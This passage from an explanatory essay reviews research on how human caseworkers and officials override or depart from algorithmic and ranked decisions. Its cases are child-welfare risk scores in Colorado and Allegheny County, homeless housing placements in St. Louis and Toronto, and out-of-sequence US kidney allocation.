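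Written notes from the discussions give this explanation some support. With the tool, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to use words about siblings and custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The fall in harm came almost entirely from difficult cases, such as those in which the team had written "unclear" or a question mark. The shifts in vocabulary are small, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well as the score. They also suggest that workers picked out the children who would gain most from a visit, which fits the results, but nobody measured how much individual children benefited.

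### A simulated rule without people

No group in the trial tested whether the county could have done better by using the score alone to decide whom to investigate, because the law requires investigating some low-scoring children and forbids investigating some high-scoring ones. Grimon and Mills simulated this policy instead. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk, and assumed the agency investigated the top 30%.

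Where the teams and the simulated rule agreed, the researchers used the harm that actually followed. The other cases needed assumptions. If a team had investigated a child whom the rule would leave alone, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the algorithm heavily, since it treats all those visits as useless. If the rule would have investigated a child whom the team left alone, they estimated the child's harm as

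max(y − R, H)

where y is the harm that occurred, R is the assumed benefit of a visit, and H is the lowest possible value, that of a child with no relevant hospital visits. They repeated the calculation for a range of values of R, and assumed each time that every child would gain the same amount unless the floor H prevented it.

For any R below one standard deviation, children did slightly better under teams with the tool than under this best case for the algorithm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One standard deviation is a generous upper limit, about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. The paper's abstract claims that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. The simulation supports a weaker claim, that they did at least about as well as an algorithm under assumptions that strongly favored it.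 This result also applies only to this score. When the researchers ranked children by the harm they later suffered, which no one can know in advance, the simulated rule did better than the teams if visits were very effective, so a much better predictor might too.

The simulated rule would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did, with or without the tool. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the rule would have reduced harm more.

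The results for Black children are much less certain. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but the margins of error included no change. An earlier draft reported strong statistical evidence on these gaps, but the researchers withdrew it after tracing it to a fault in how their software ran the test.

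The county is also unusually white (92%) and richer than average, and it investigates a smaller share of reports than most agencies. Its workers decide in groups, which may matter because a colleague can question a hasty reading of a score. The study is part of a wider research programme led by developers of such tools, though it relies on hospital records from outside the agency. Another trial of a similar tool could not measure effects on children, partly because of the pandemic.

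Transcripts from Douglas County, also in Colorado, show that workers there treated a similar score in much the same way. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that workers ignored middling scores and noticed very high or low ones, but seldom changed a decision to match. Workers who disagreed with a score said it relied too much on the past and lacked context. The study found no principled resistance to the tool.

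### Allegheny County's high-score rule

A county could require an investigation for the highest scores and leave the other decisions to staff. The Colorado data suggest that this rule would help much less when staff can already see the scores. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had one. A compulsory investigation would have reached some badly harmed children in the first group.

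Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the predecessor of the Colorado tools, in August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse, so the tool matters for other reports, which the county may dismiss. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a call screener gathers information and makes a recommendation before running the tool. A supervisor then sees the recommendation and the tool's result and decides whether to investigate.

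The first version combined two models. One predicted removal within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted a repeat report within two years if it did not. Staff saw the higher of the two scores, for the highest-scoring child in the family. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but a supervisor could still dismiss the report by documenting a reason. About 29% of the children in these discretionary reports met the threshold.

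Supervisors used this power often. According to Cheng and colleagues, supervisors dismissed the reports about 21% of the children with the label, while an earlier study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova implies that they did so in 34% of cases. The two studies cover different periods and treat faulty scores differently, but these differences may not account for the whole gap.

Both figures are far above the rate among Polish clerks, who also had to justify a change, so the effort of giving reasons can't be the only thing that determines how often officials override. In Allegheny, accepting the label made more work because the agency had to staff the resulting investigation. The screener had also formed an opinion before seeing the score.

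### The period of wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault made the software read some records as zero, so staff saw incorrect scores, though most errors were small. This created an experiment that no agency could ethically run on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

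Workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, but among cases whose correct score met the high-score rule, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff followed the algorithm's scores less closely when the scores were wrong. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled "mandatory", but 57% of those labeled that way by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases scored between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited, more than half of the underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

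These overrides were almost certainly better than always following the displayed score. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to screeners still being able to open the records that the software had misread, and having learned the job before the tool existed. But a score counted as wrong here only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. It is easier to notice that a score leaves out a family's history than that a correctly calculated score misstates a child's risk. The check was also incomplete, because workers still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label.

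Workers' ability to catch an algorithm's errors may weaken as staff change. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the algorithm's scores more closely than those of colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. An agency that relies on workers to catch errors therefore has to keep teaching new ones to decide without the score.

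### Racial gaps with and without workers

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a simulated policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They used correct scores throughout and counted each child once per report.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
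| Workers with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Score alone, August 2016 to May 2018 (simulated) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

Workers investigated 2,403 fewer Black children and 407 more white children than would have been investigated using the score alone with a threshold of 15. That threshold gives a total number of investigations similar to the real one, but it also produces one of the largest gaps. At every other threshold from 10 to 20, workers' decisions were still less unequal than decisions based on the score alone.

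The researchers watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors to find out how this happened. Workers weighed everything they knew about a report and adjusted for what the tool could not take into account. They departed from the score in both directions for both Black and white families, rather than simply adding white families and removing Black ones.

The comparison with the period before the tool is weaker evidence because it has no control group. The gap narrowed by about 2 points, while the share of children investigated rose in both groups. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, analysed the same two years for the county. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the evaluation, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. It made decisions to investigate more accurate and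 decisions to dismiss perhaps slightly less accurate.

If children in one group face more danger, equal investigation rates would leave some of them without help, so a smaller gap is not necessarily better for children. The score predicted its target outcomes better than workers did, but Cheng and colleagues concluded from the interviews that workers were pursuing different outcomes. The Allegheny figures show that overrides made investigations more equal, but the Colorado trial provides much stronger evidence that discretion and a score together can reduce harm.

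### The dispute over the records

Critics object that such a tool predicts the agency's behaviour from records of its past behaviour. Officials and judges decide whether to remove a child, and *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* argues that a score can reproduce caseworkers' biases while looking neutral. Each report and investigation also leaves a record, which can raise a family's score the next time somebody calls about them.

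Poor families tend to appear more often in public records. The first version of Allegheny's tool used data on public assistance, publicly funded mental health care and criminal history. Therapy that a family pays for privately does not appear in these data. *Incident 502*, an entry in a register of harms attributed to AI, summarises an American Civil Liberties Union analysis that found the tool led to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents.

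The history that counts against parents may include harm that others did to them. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* describes Davene Roseborough, who entered foster care in New York at eight, was abused there, and later lost her own son to foster care for five years. The city's separate risk score is based partly on whether a parent was abused as a child.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which affected families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of these tools. De-Arteaga and colleagues, drawing on the same line of research, add that people's comfort depended on how much they trusted the agency and on how it would share the scores.

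The developers and the county defend the tool on several grounds. They chose removal as the outcome to predict because it is one of the most reliable signs of serious danger in an agency's records, and in Allegheny it requires a judge's order (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, two ethicists commissioned by the county, judged the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than what it replaced. The second version, introduced at the end of 2018, dropped the data on public assistance. The county also stresses that staff make the decision.

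The best answer to critics comes from hospital records, which are independent of the agency's own. In Colorado, children with higher risk scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across race, sex and income. In Colorado, at least, the score therefore predicts harm as well as official behaviour. This does not settle whether poor families should face more investigations. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties and found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but raised them among poorer children. The critics' concern about poverty therefore has broader support than the claim that the tools, as agencies use them, widen racial gaps.

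### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as support for professional judgement and says that it estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In a more exact account from 2024, the county says the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal. The difference matters to a supervisor deciding whether to override, because a child can suffer harm without being removed, and the score is only indirect evidence of harm.

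Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped similar commercial tools after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy about how they worked, according to Cheng and colleagues, though Los Angeles later turned to the Allegheny team for a new one. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter critical of the tools, reports that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination by Allegheny's tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government offered child welfare agencies $6m in 2026 to pilot predictive tools, including for decisions about hotline calls, with further funding rounds planned for 2027 and 2028.

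## Housing for homeless households in St. Louis

Allegheny's supervisors could dismiss as many high-scoring reports as they were willing to explain. Caseworkers who place homeless households have less room for exceptions, because giving one household a place out of turn leaves another without it. Researchers have used 2008 to 2014 records from St. Louis, Missouri, to look for signs that caseworkers ration these exceptions. The city had no scoring system at the time, so the researchers had to infer the caseworkers' usual practice from the placements.

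### Ranking households by vulnerability

About 1.5 million people use homeless services in the United States each year. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) lists five kinds of federal help, from least to most intensive: prevention for people about to lose a home, emergency shelter, rapid rehousing, transitional housing and permanent supportive housing. Transitional housing is scarcer than emergency shelter but generally does more to keep a household from becoming homeless again.

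The American and Canadian governments now require local services to coordinate how they hand out this help. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. People enter through a known point, such as a call centre, and a worker assesses them with a standard questionnaire. The service then ranks these people and matches those at the top to whatever help is available. The aim is to replace a system in which agencies helped whoever reached them first.

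Many communities use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). A worker asks a fixed set of questions about health, past homelessness, safety and similar topics. Answers that signal a problem add points, and a higher total moves the person up the queue for housing. The score depends on what people say about themselves, but very vulnerable people cannot always speak up for themselves. Many also distrust staff after bad experiences and refuse to answer intrusive questions, so someone with many problems may score low. According to Moon, Saxena and colleagues, researchers have found that such tools are often biased against historically marginalised groups, and the creators of the VI-SPDAT no longer support it.

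Like the risk scores in child protection, even an accurate vulnerability score does not measure how much a place in a housing program would help. Someone with a severe mental illness may need permanent support and soon lose transitional housing, while a 20-year-old with a part-time job may need only a year of stability to stay housed for good. Agencies constantly face this conflict, because policy often requires them to serve the most vulnerable first, but evaluators judge them by how many households stay housed.

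### A caseworker with K overrides

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) treat the conflict as a problem of timing. In their model, one housing place opens in each period, such as a week, and two households need it. The official rule gives it to the more vulnerable household. The caseworker can see how much each household would gain and may give the place to the less vulnerable one, but only K times in T periods. K represents the practical limits on exceptions, such as free places, staff time and a supervisor's tolerance.

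If I is the improvement that the place would bring to a household, the gain from an override is

Δ = max(0, I of the less vulnerable household − I of the more vulnerable one)

The model assumes that a household's vulnerability is unrelated to how much it would gain, so an override would raise total welfare half the time. With ten households competing for each place, the most vulnerable would gain the most only one time in ten. Real agencies may have fewer good opportunities to override than the model implies, because people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more in most of the trials that Sharma and Wilder compared.

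Let V(τ, k) be the total welfare the caseworker can expect with τ weeks and k overrides left, if she uses them as well as possible. She calculates it backwards from the end, where V(0, k) = 0:

V(τ, k) = μ + E[max{V(τ−1, k), Δ + V(τ−1, k−1)}]

Here μ is the expected welfare in one week under the official rule. The two terms inside the brackets are the results of keeping the override and of spending it. She should therefore override only if there is a gain and

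Δ ≥ V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later. It falls as time runs out, because she has fewer chances to use what she has saved, and it is lower when she has many overrides left.

### Two weeks and one override

Suppose the caseworker has two weeks and one override, and improvements follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one year of stable housing, so the larger an improvement is, the rarer it is.

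In the second week she has no reason to save the override, so she uses it if the less vulnerable household would gain more at all. This happens half the time, and when it does, the difference averages one year (a property of the exponential distribution). An override that she keeps is therefore worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 years, which is her threshold in the first week. The chance that the first week's gain exceeds it is

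½ × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.303

She should therefore override in the first week about 30% of the time. The expected gains under other rules show how much this patience is worth:

| How the caseworker uses the override | Expected gain over two weeks, in years of stable housing |
|---|---|
| Always saves it for the second week | 0.50 |
| Uses it at the first gain of any size | 0.75 |
| Uses it in the first week only for a gain of at least 0.5 | 0.80 |
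| Knows both weeks' gains in advance | 0.88 |
| Has an override for each week | 1.00 |

The best available rule for timing the override gains only 7% more than using it at the first opportunity. A second override would add considerably more than better timing does.

Measuring the gains in months instead of years multiplies every improvement by 12. The threshold becomes 6 months, the mean improvement becomes 12, and the chance of overriding in the first week is ½ × e^(−6/12), which is still 0.303. The chance also stays the same if a place brings 12 times as much benefit, because the value of waiting grows by the same factor as the gain available today. Adding a fixed amount to every household's improvement has no effect either, because the amount cancels when the caseworker compares today's gain with the value of waiting. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of weeks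 and overrides, provided that the shape of the distribution stays the same. A low override rate in the model is therefore not evidence that the possible gains are small.

The distribution of gains matters because a few very large gains raise the value of waiting without raising the typical gain. Suppose that in one city half the weeks offer a gain of 1 and the rest offer nothing. In another, half the weeks offer 0.2, one week in a hundred offers 40, and the rest offer nothing. The average is 0.5 in both cities, so a caseworker with two weeks and one override should use it in the first week only if the gain exceeds 0.5. She therefore overrides in half of all first weeks in the first city, but in only one in a hundred in the second. She is right to pass up the gains of 0.2 there, because a single gain of 40 is worth 200 of them.

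This effect is milder in the paper's simulations. The chance of overriding in the first week is 32% when the mean improvement is 1 with little spread, and falls to 20% when there is a long tail of rare, very large improvements. A simulated caseworker with five overrides for 20 weeks saves most of them for the final weeks when the tail is long, but uses them at a nearly constant rate when it is short.

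### Inferring the usual practice

St. Louis caseworkers weighed vulnerability against likely benefit as they saw fit. Pokharel and colleagues used records from 75 agencies to recover the caseworkers' usual practice. They trained decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, to predict where each household went. The trees could use 34 facts, such as age, income, disability and the number of calls to the city's hotline, but were limited to four questions in a row. The researchers kept back 30% of the households, or 1,907, to test the predictions, which implies about 6,400 in all.

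The results look like rules of thumb that a busy person might use. Under one rule, a household goes to transitional housing if its head is a man who makes no more than $666.50 a month and either has called the hotline before or is under 23. The tree scores a household that went to transitional housing higher than one that did not about 87% of the time. The figure for emergency shelter is 76%. A much more complicated model using the same facts reaches about 95% for both, so caseworkers were more consistent than the short rules alone suggest.

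In the 2026 study, a departure is any caseworker placement that differed from the tree's prediction. The study covers only emergency shelter and transitional housing, and the departure rate between the two was 21.3%. In an upgrade, the tree predicted emergency shelter and the caseworker chose transitional housing, and a downgrade is the reverse.

These departures are not overrides in the strict sense, because no caseworker saw the tree's prediction. The tree summarises what caseworkers usually did, whereas the official rule in the model always serves the more vulnerable household. Any mistake the tree makes counts as a departure, and the researchers cannot tell how many of the 21.3% are mistakes, since nobody wrote the routine down at the time. The figure was 23.4% when they used trees of two levels, 19.7% with six levels, and 18.8% with the most flexible model.

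### Whether the departures helped

Caseworkers mostly made exceptions for less vulnerable households, whether they were upgrading or downgrading them. To test whether these exceptions helped, the researchers estimated how each household's placement changed its chances of returning to homeless services. They then compared the upgraded households with 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households that the tree would also have sent to a shelter. The upgraded households gained more than nearly all of the random groups. The effect on downgraded households did not clearly differ from what it would have been for a random group. Both results held for every tree size they tried.

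On these estimates, the upgrades count as good overrides. The caseworkers did not have the estimates but apparently recognised who would benefit. The Swiss caseworkers' choices, by contrast, did no better than random assignment.

Like the Swiss estimates, however, these come from records rather than a trial. If caseworkers tended to give transitional housing to people who seemed likely to cope without it, the estimates overstate the housing's effect.

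### Free places

To test whether caseworkers ration their exceptions over time, Pokharel and colleagues counted how many people had left each service in the previous seven days, as a sign of free places. This table shows what happened when that number was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation:

| Departures from the service in the previous week | Change in the odds of an upgrade | Change in the odds of a downgrade |
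|---|---|---|
| 5.7 more people left emergency shelter | −16% | +16% |
| 4.4 more people left transitional housing | +10% | −19% |

The 10% increase is the least certain of these figures, since a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Caseworkers moved households towards whichever service had space, but the total override rate hardly changed. The paper's abstract describes this less exactly, as override rates rising when places become free.

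In the model, caseworkers need less reason to make an exception when a place is free. But a simpler explanation fits equally well. If a household matches the usual pattern for transitional housing and every place is full, it goes to a shelter whatever the caseworker thinks. When people move out, the next such household gets a place, and the downgrade rate falls even though no one has rationed places. The researchers argue that availability alone cannot explain the result, because they compare households with the same predicted placement. However, the tree has no information about which places were free, so this comparison does not rule out availability as the explanation. The researchers accept that the result fits any theory in which scarcity affects discretion, and describe it only as a check that the model is consistent with the data.

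### Mondays and October

Departures were most common on Mondays, when the odds were 24% higher than from Tuesday to Friday. If the usual rate is 21%, the Monday rate is about 25%. They were also common in October, the first month of the federal fiscal year. Compared with October, the odds were 30% lower in November, 41% lower in December and 29% lower in June. According to the model, caseworkers might use their exceptions early if very large gains are rare or absent, because they then have little reason to wait.

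Staffing and intake could produce the same pattern. Fewer people work at weekends, and they may leave difficult decisions for Monday. A different mix of households on Mondays could also raise the share of placements that depart from the usual practice, though a busy Monday alone would not. People who have waited all weekend may be in worse shape than those who arrive on a Wednesday, and the short rules may suit them less well. October likewise brings new budgets and reporting cycles. The researchers therefore present the calendar results as a description of when departures happen, not as evidence about the gains.

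Other findings also cast doubt on the idea that caseworkers were spending an allowance. In the model, an upgrade uses up an override and a downgrade saves one. The Monday peak is statistically clear for downgrades and for all departures together, but not for upgrades, and upgrades were no more common in October than in the rest of the year. Departures also did not decline steadily over the year. By February the odds of a departure were only 7% below October's, which looks more like a dip around the winter holidays than an allowance running out.

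In the model's examples, the caseworker also shows very little tendency to act early. In the two-week simulations, only one distribution made the caseworker more likely to act in the first week than in the second, by about 2 percentage points.

The researchers also tested whether vacant transitional places affected caseworkers' decisions more strongly as the year went on, as they might if caseworkers were managing an annual allowance. They found no sign of this in 1,329 days of placements between October 2008 and September 2013.

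The paper suggests that software should help caseworkers decide when to save an exception, as well as which households deserve one. The St. Louis records give little support for building such a tool. They contain better evidence that caseworkers chose the right households than that they timed their exceptions well.

### Working around a score

After the study period, federal policy required services to use vulnerability scores, so American caseworkers now have a recommendation they can override, but some change the score instead. Moon and colleagues describe an earlier interview study by Karusala and colleagues, in which workers sometimes reassessed a client when the score did not match their own view of the person's vulnerability. They then used the new score to justify the placement they wanted. Polish clerks hid overrides in much the same way, through the answers they entered.

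Even with every version of the score, an auditor could not easily tell whether a worker had invented a problem or a client had disclosed a real one only at the second interview. Late disclosure is plausible because many homeless people have little trust in the staff who question them.

Moon and colleagues studied how staff collect this information in Toronto by interviewing 31 workers and observing 21 for about 60 hours over three months. Workers relied on rules of thumb when clients would not share information or services were short of resources, and they updated records as clients told them more. A score from the first meeting may therefore be out of date by the time a place becomes free, and a predictive model trained on such records has the same problem.

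Toronto designed its own assessment, which starts by identifying a person's immediate needs, then tracks whether they have the documents for a housing application, and later covers the support they will need once housed. This gives staff several chances to correct a mistake, but repeated assessments take time. Another study that Moon and colleagues cite found that paperwork can take staff away from helping clients directly.

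### People below the cutoff

A strict ranking harms people just outside the priority group most when there are very few places. Moon and Guha illustrate this with Toronto shelter data from October 2024. They suppose that the city has housing for 468 people, 5% of those in shelters, and serves all families before any single adults. Refugee claimants are more likely than others to be in families, so 5.5% of them would get a place, compared with 4.4% of everyone else.

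An administrator may consider a difference of 1.1 percentage points small, while someone waiting for a home may see that refugee claimants have a 26% better chance. If the city instead gave families 70% of the places and single adults 30%, that advantage would fall to 13%. A gap can also change on one measure but not the other. If one group's chance of getting a place rises from 40% to 41% and another's from 1% to 2%, the difference stays at 39 points, but the first group goes from 40 times as likely to get a place to about 20 times as likely.

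The paradox in the paper's title is that a policy meant to protect the worst-off can create a new group of people who are worse off. Moon and Guha cite the anthropologist Joanne Passaro, who argued that efforts to protect homeless women and children left single men at the bottom of every list. They conclude that governments should not treat an efficient ranking as a reason to provide fewer places, because relative gaps can grow sharply as places become scarce.

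That conclusion is sound, but the example does not show that sharing places is better than ranking. The researchers chose the 70/30 split arbitrarily and did not estimate how much families or single adults would gain from housing. Giving 30% of the places to single adults narrows the gap but leaves fewer places for families, whom the city may have had good reason to put first. Lotteries would give everyone a chance, but Moon and Guha recognise that people may find them unacceptable when some needs are much more urgent than others.

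The model also covers only one round of allocation and leaves out caseworkers' discretion, which could widen or narrow the gaps. Under a strict ranking, a household below the cutoff can get a place only if a caseworker makes an exception. In St. Louis, the upgraded households were less vulnerable than similar groups and seemed to gain more from transitional housing. Enforcing a vulnerability ranking without exceptions would probably have left many of them in shelters.

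## Donor kidneys given outside the ranked list

In the United States, a computer follows a published national policy to rank the candidates for each kidney from a deceased donor. The organisation that recovered the kidney must offer it to them in that order. In 2024 these organisations departed from this order for more than one in five of the kidneys that were transplanted.

### The match run

About 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for who gets one, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), supervises it. When a donor's organs become available, software rules out candidates with the wrong blood type or body size and ranks the rest in a numbered list called the match run. A candidate's position for a kidney depends mainly on waiting time, according to *Expedited Transplant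 Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026). The rules also give priority to children, people near the donor, and people whose antibodies would attack most donated organs.

The match run ranks candidates by the policy's standard of fairness, but it does not predict which candidates' doctors will accept the kidney. The organ procurement organisation that recovered the kidney, one of 55 non-profits in the country that each serve a territory, contacts the first candidate's hospital. If the doctor declines, perhaps because the donor was old, staff move on to the next candidate. This refusal is not an override, because the policy leaves that choice to the doctor.

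Refusals take time, and a kidney deteriorates outside the body. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that staff offer a quarter of transplanted kidneys to at least 73 candidates before someone accepts. Kidney offers rose from 7.9 million in 2015 to 29.3 million in 2022, according to HealthDay.

### How an open offer works

Suppose ten hospitals have declined a kidney for the first 28 candidates. Instead of trying candidate 29, the staff call a hospital they think is more willing to take such kidneys and let it choose any of its patients. This is called an open offer. The hospital picks someone at position 462. The staff then enter a bypass code, such as 863, for the candidates they skipped. Code 863 means they were trying to place the kidney faster. The skipped candidates' doctors may never learn that a kidney was available.

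An open offer departs from the ranking twice, because the organisation chooses the hospital and the hospital chooses the patient. Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025) found in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* that nearly all out-of-sequence kidney offers in 2022 and 2023 were open offers.

A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), reports that in April 2024, 15-year-old Marcus Edsall-Parr was first on the list for a kidney in exceptional condition from a Texas donor. His antibodies ruled out almost every other donor. The kidney had gone to a hospital in Illinois for a multi-organ transplant, which had priority, but the hospital cancelled that operation. The procurement organisation, LifeGift, then made the Illinois hospital an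 open offer. The kidney went to a man in his forties who was 3,557 places further down the list and had waited less than six months.

LifeGift's chief executive said the organization had acted in good faith to place the kidney. Using the kidney where it already was took the least effort, but it had been outside the donor's body for only 10 hours, kidneys can last up to 48 hours on a pump, and Marcus's surgeon had offered to collect it himself. Marcus later received a less compatible kidney and still needed dialysis two days a week.

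### From rare exception to routine

Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, puts the share of all organs allocated out of sequence at about 1% in 2019 and 18% in 2024. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* gives a higher starting figure of 1 in 45 organs (about 2%) in 2018. Both describe a large increase.

For kidneys alone, King, Husain and colleagues (2022), in *Deceased donor kidneys allocated out of sequence by organ procurement organizations*, counted 1,544 out-of-sequence transplants from 2015 to 2019, or about 300 a year. Yu and colleagues' figures cover the following five years. The last two columns of this table include only donors whose other kidney went to someone in sequence:

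| Year | All out-of-sequence kidneys | Median position at which staff left the list | Median number of hospitals offered the kidney first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 328 | 393 | 14 |
| 2021 | 789 | 66 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,089 | 46 | 13 |
| 2023 | 3,489 | 27 | 10 |
| 2024 | 4,595 | 28 | 10 |

In 2024, 22.6% of kidney transplants from deceased donors were out of sequence, meaning the kidney was given outside the ranked list. Among all out-of-sequence kidneys, the median position at which staff left the list fell from 466 to 29.

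The fall from 393 to 28 exaggerates how much sooner staff left the ranked list. Most of it happened between 2020 and 2021, when the number of hospitals that received an offer before staff left the list hardly changed. In March 2021, OPTN replaced regional boundaries with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor. Before then, patients of a few local hospitals had probably filled the top of many lists. The circle mixed in patients from many hospitals, so staff could reach a dozen hospitals within far fewer positions. Staff now typically leave the list after offers to ten hospitals, down from fourteen.

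New performance grades also gave the organisations a reason to hurry. In 2020 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies them, decided to grade them on how many organs they recovered and how many of those organs were transplanted. From 2026 the lowest performers could lose their territories. Staff are supposed to follow the order of the match run, but a transplant counts towards the grade whoever receives the organ.

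In 2022 and 2023, organisations' out-of-sequence rates for kidneys ranged from 0% to 43%, and five organisations accounted for 29% of all such placements. Some set their own time limits. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then lowered the limit to eight hours and later to six, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. On average, kidneys are transplanted after 20 hours outside the body.

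The newspaper also reports less defensible reasons. Former employees in South Carolina said that when they were too busy to work through the list, managers told them to call doctors on a spreadsheet of preferred contacts. The organisation's chief executive said it used the spreadsheet only for organs at risk of going to waste. Hospitals pay a fixed fee for each organ, so the organisation also saves on staff costs when it places one quickly.

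### Who gained and who lost

Yu and colleagues compared the recipients of 4,313 pairs of kidneys. Each pair came from one donor, and staff placed one kidney in sequence and the other out of sequence.

| | Recipient in sequence | Recipient out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median age | 57 | 60 |
| Median years on dialysis, among those who had started | 4.7 | 2.7 |
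| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 10.9% |

Some of these differences would arise whenever kidneys are given outside a list that ranks people mainly by waiting time, since a person at position 462 will usually have waited less than a person at position 9. The comparison does not show that staff or doctors favoured patients because they were insured or educated. The choice of hospital probably contributed, since Liyanage and colleagues found that out-of-sequence kidneys went disproportionately to large transplant centres and to those with more white and more educated patients on their waiting lists.

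Hospitals also have their own reasons for choosing particular patients. At least 16 have kept "hot lists" of people to call when an open offer arrives. Doctors told the Times that these patients might live nearby, have fewer complications or be too old to wait their turn. One hospital said its list contained people who had agreed to accept lower-quality organs. Healthier recipients are also more likely to survive the first year, and the government monitors each hospital's first-year survival rate.

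Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* that recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys at the University of Wisconsin had waited 996 days on average, compared with 1,399 for other recipients. They were also older, but the two groups did not differ in race or sex. The racial gap in the national figures may therefore not appear at every hospital, but the study included only 89 out-of-sequence recipients and could have missed a moderate difference.

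The patients who lost out are harder to count. The Times found that more than 1,200 people died over five years after nearing the top of a waiting list for an organ, not necessarily a kidney, and being skipped. Following the list may not have prevented all of these deaths, because the patients' doctors might have declined some of the organs.

### Whether leaving the list saves kidneys

Procurement organisations say they go outside the ranked list to save organs that would otherwise be wasted. Hospitals turn down many usable organs because they worry about their survival rates, and an organ deteriorates while one doctor after another declines it. The organisations add that the government holds them responsible for the result, even though surgeons decide whether to accept an organ.

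In Bioethics Today's *Out of Sequence Offers*, the economists Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth describe a flaw in the list that supports this argument. Staff may learn a biopsy result that the ranking does not take into account. If a young donor's kidney turns out to be damaged, it is still offered first to young candidates with priority for the best kidneys. Their surgeons can reasonably wait for a better one, and their refusals delay the offer to someone who would take it. Staff who know the biopsy result therefore have information that could justify an override.

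The benefit of giving a kidney outside the ranked list depends on how likely it was to go unused. Suppose that out of 100 hard-to-place kidneys, 60 would go unused if staff kept to the list and 30 if they left it. Leaving the list saves 30 kidneys and diverts another 40 that would have gone to patients in ranked order. Suppose that out of 100 ordinary kidneys, 5 would go unused if staff kept to the list and 2 if they left it. Leaving the list then saves only 3 kidneys and diverts 95.

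Many of the kidneys given outside the list do not look hard to place. Researchers commonly call a kidney hard to place once hospitals have declined it for 100 candidates, but only 33% of the out-of-sequence kidneys in Liyanage and colleagues' study had reached that point. For 4.5%, staff left the list before anyone had declined the kidney. The out-of-sequence kidneys came more often from older donors and from donors with diabetes or high blood pressure, but the Times found that 37% of those placed out of sequence in 2024 had above-average quality scores.

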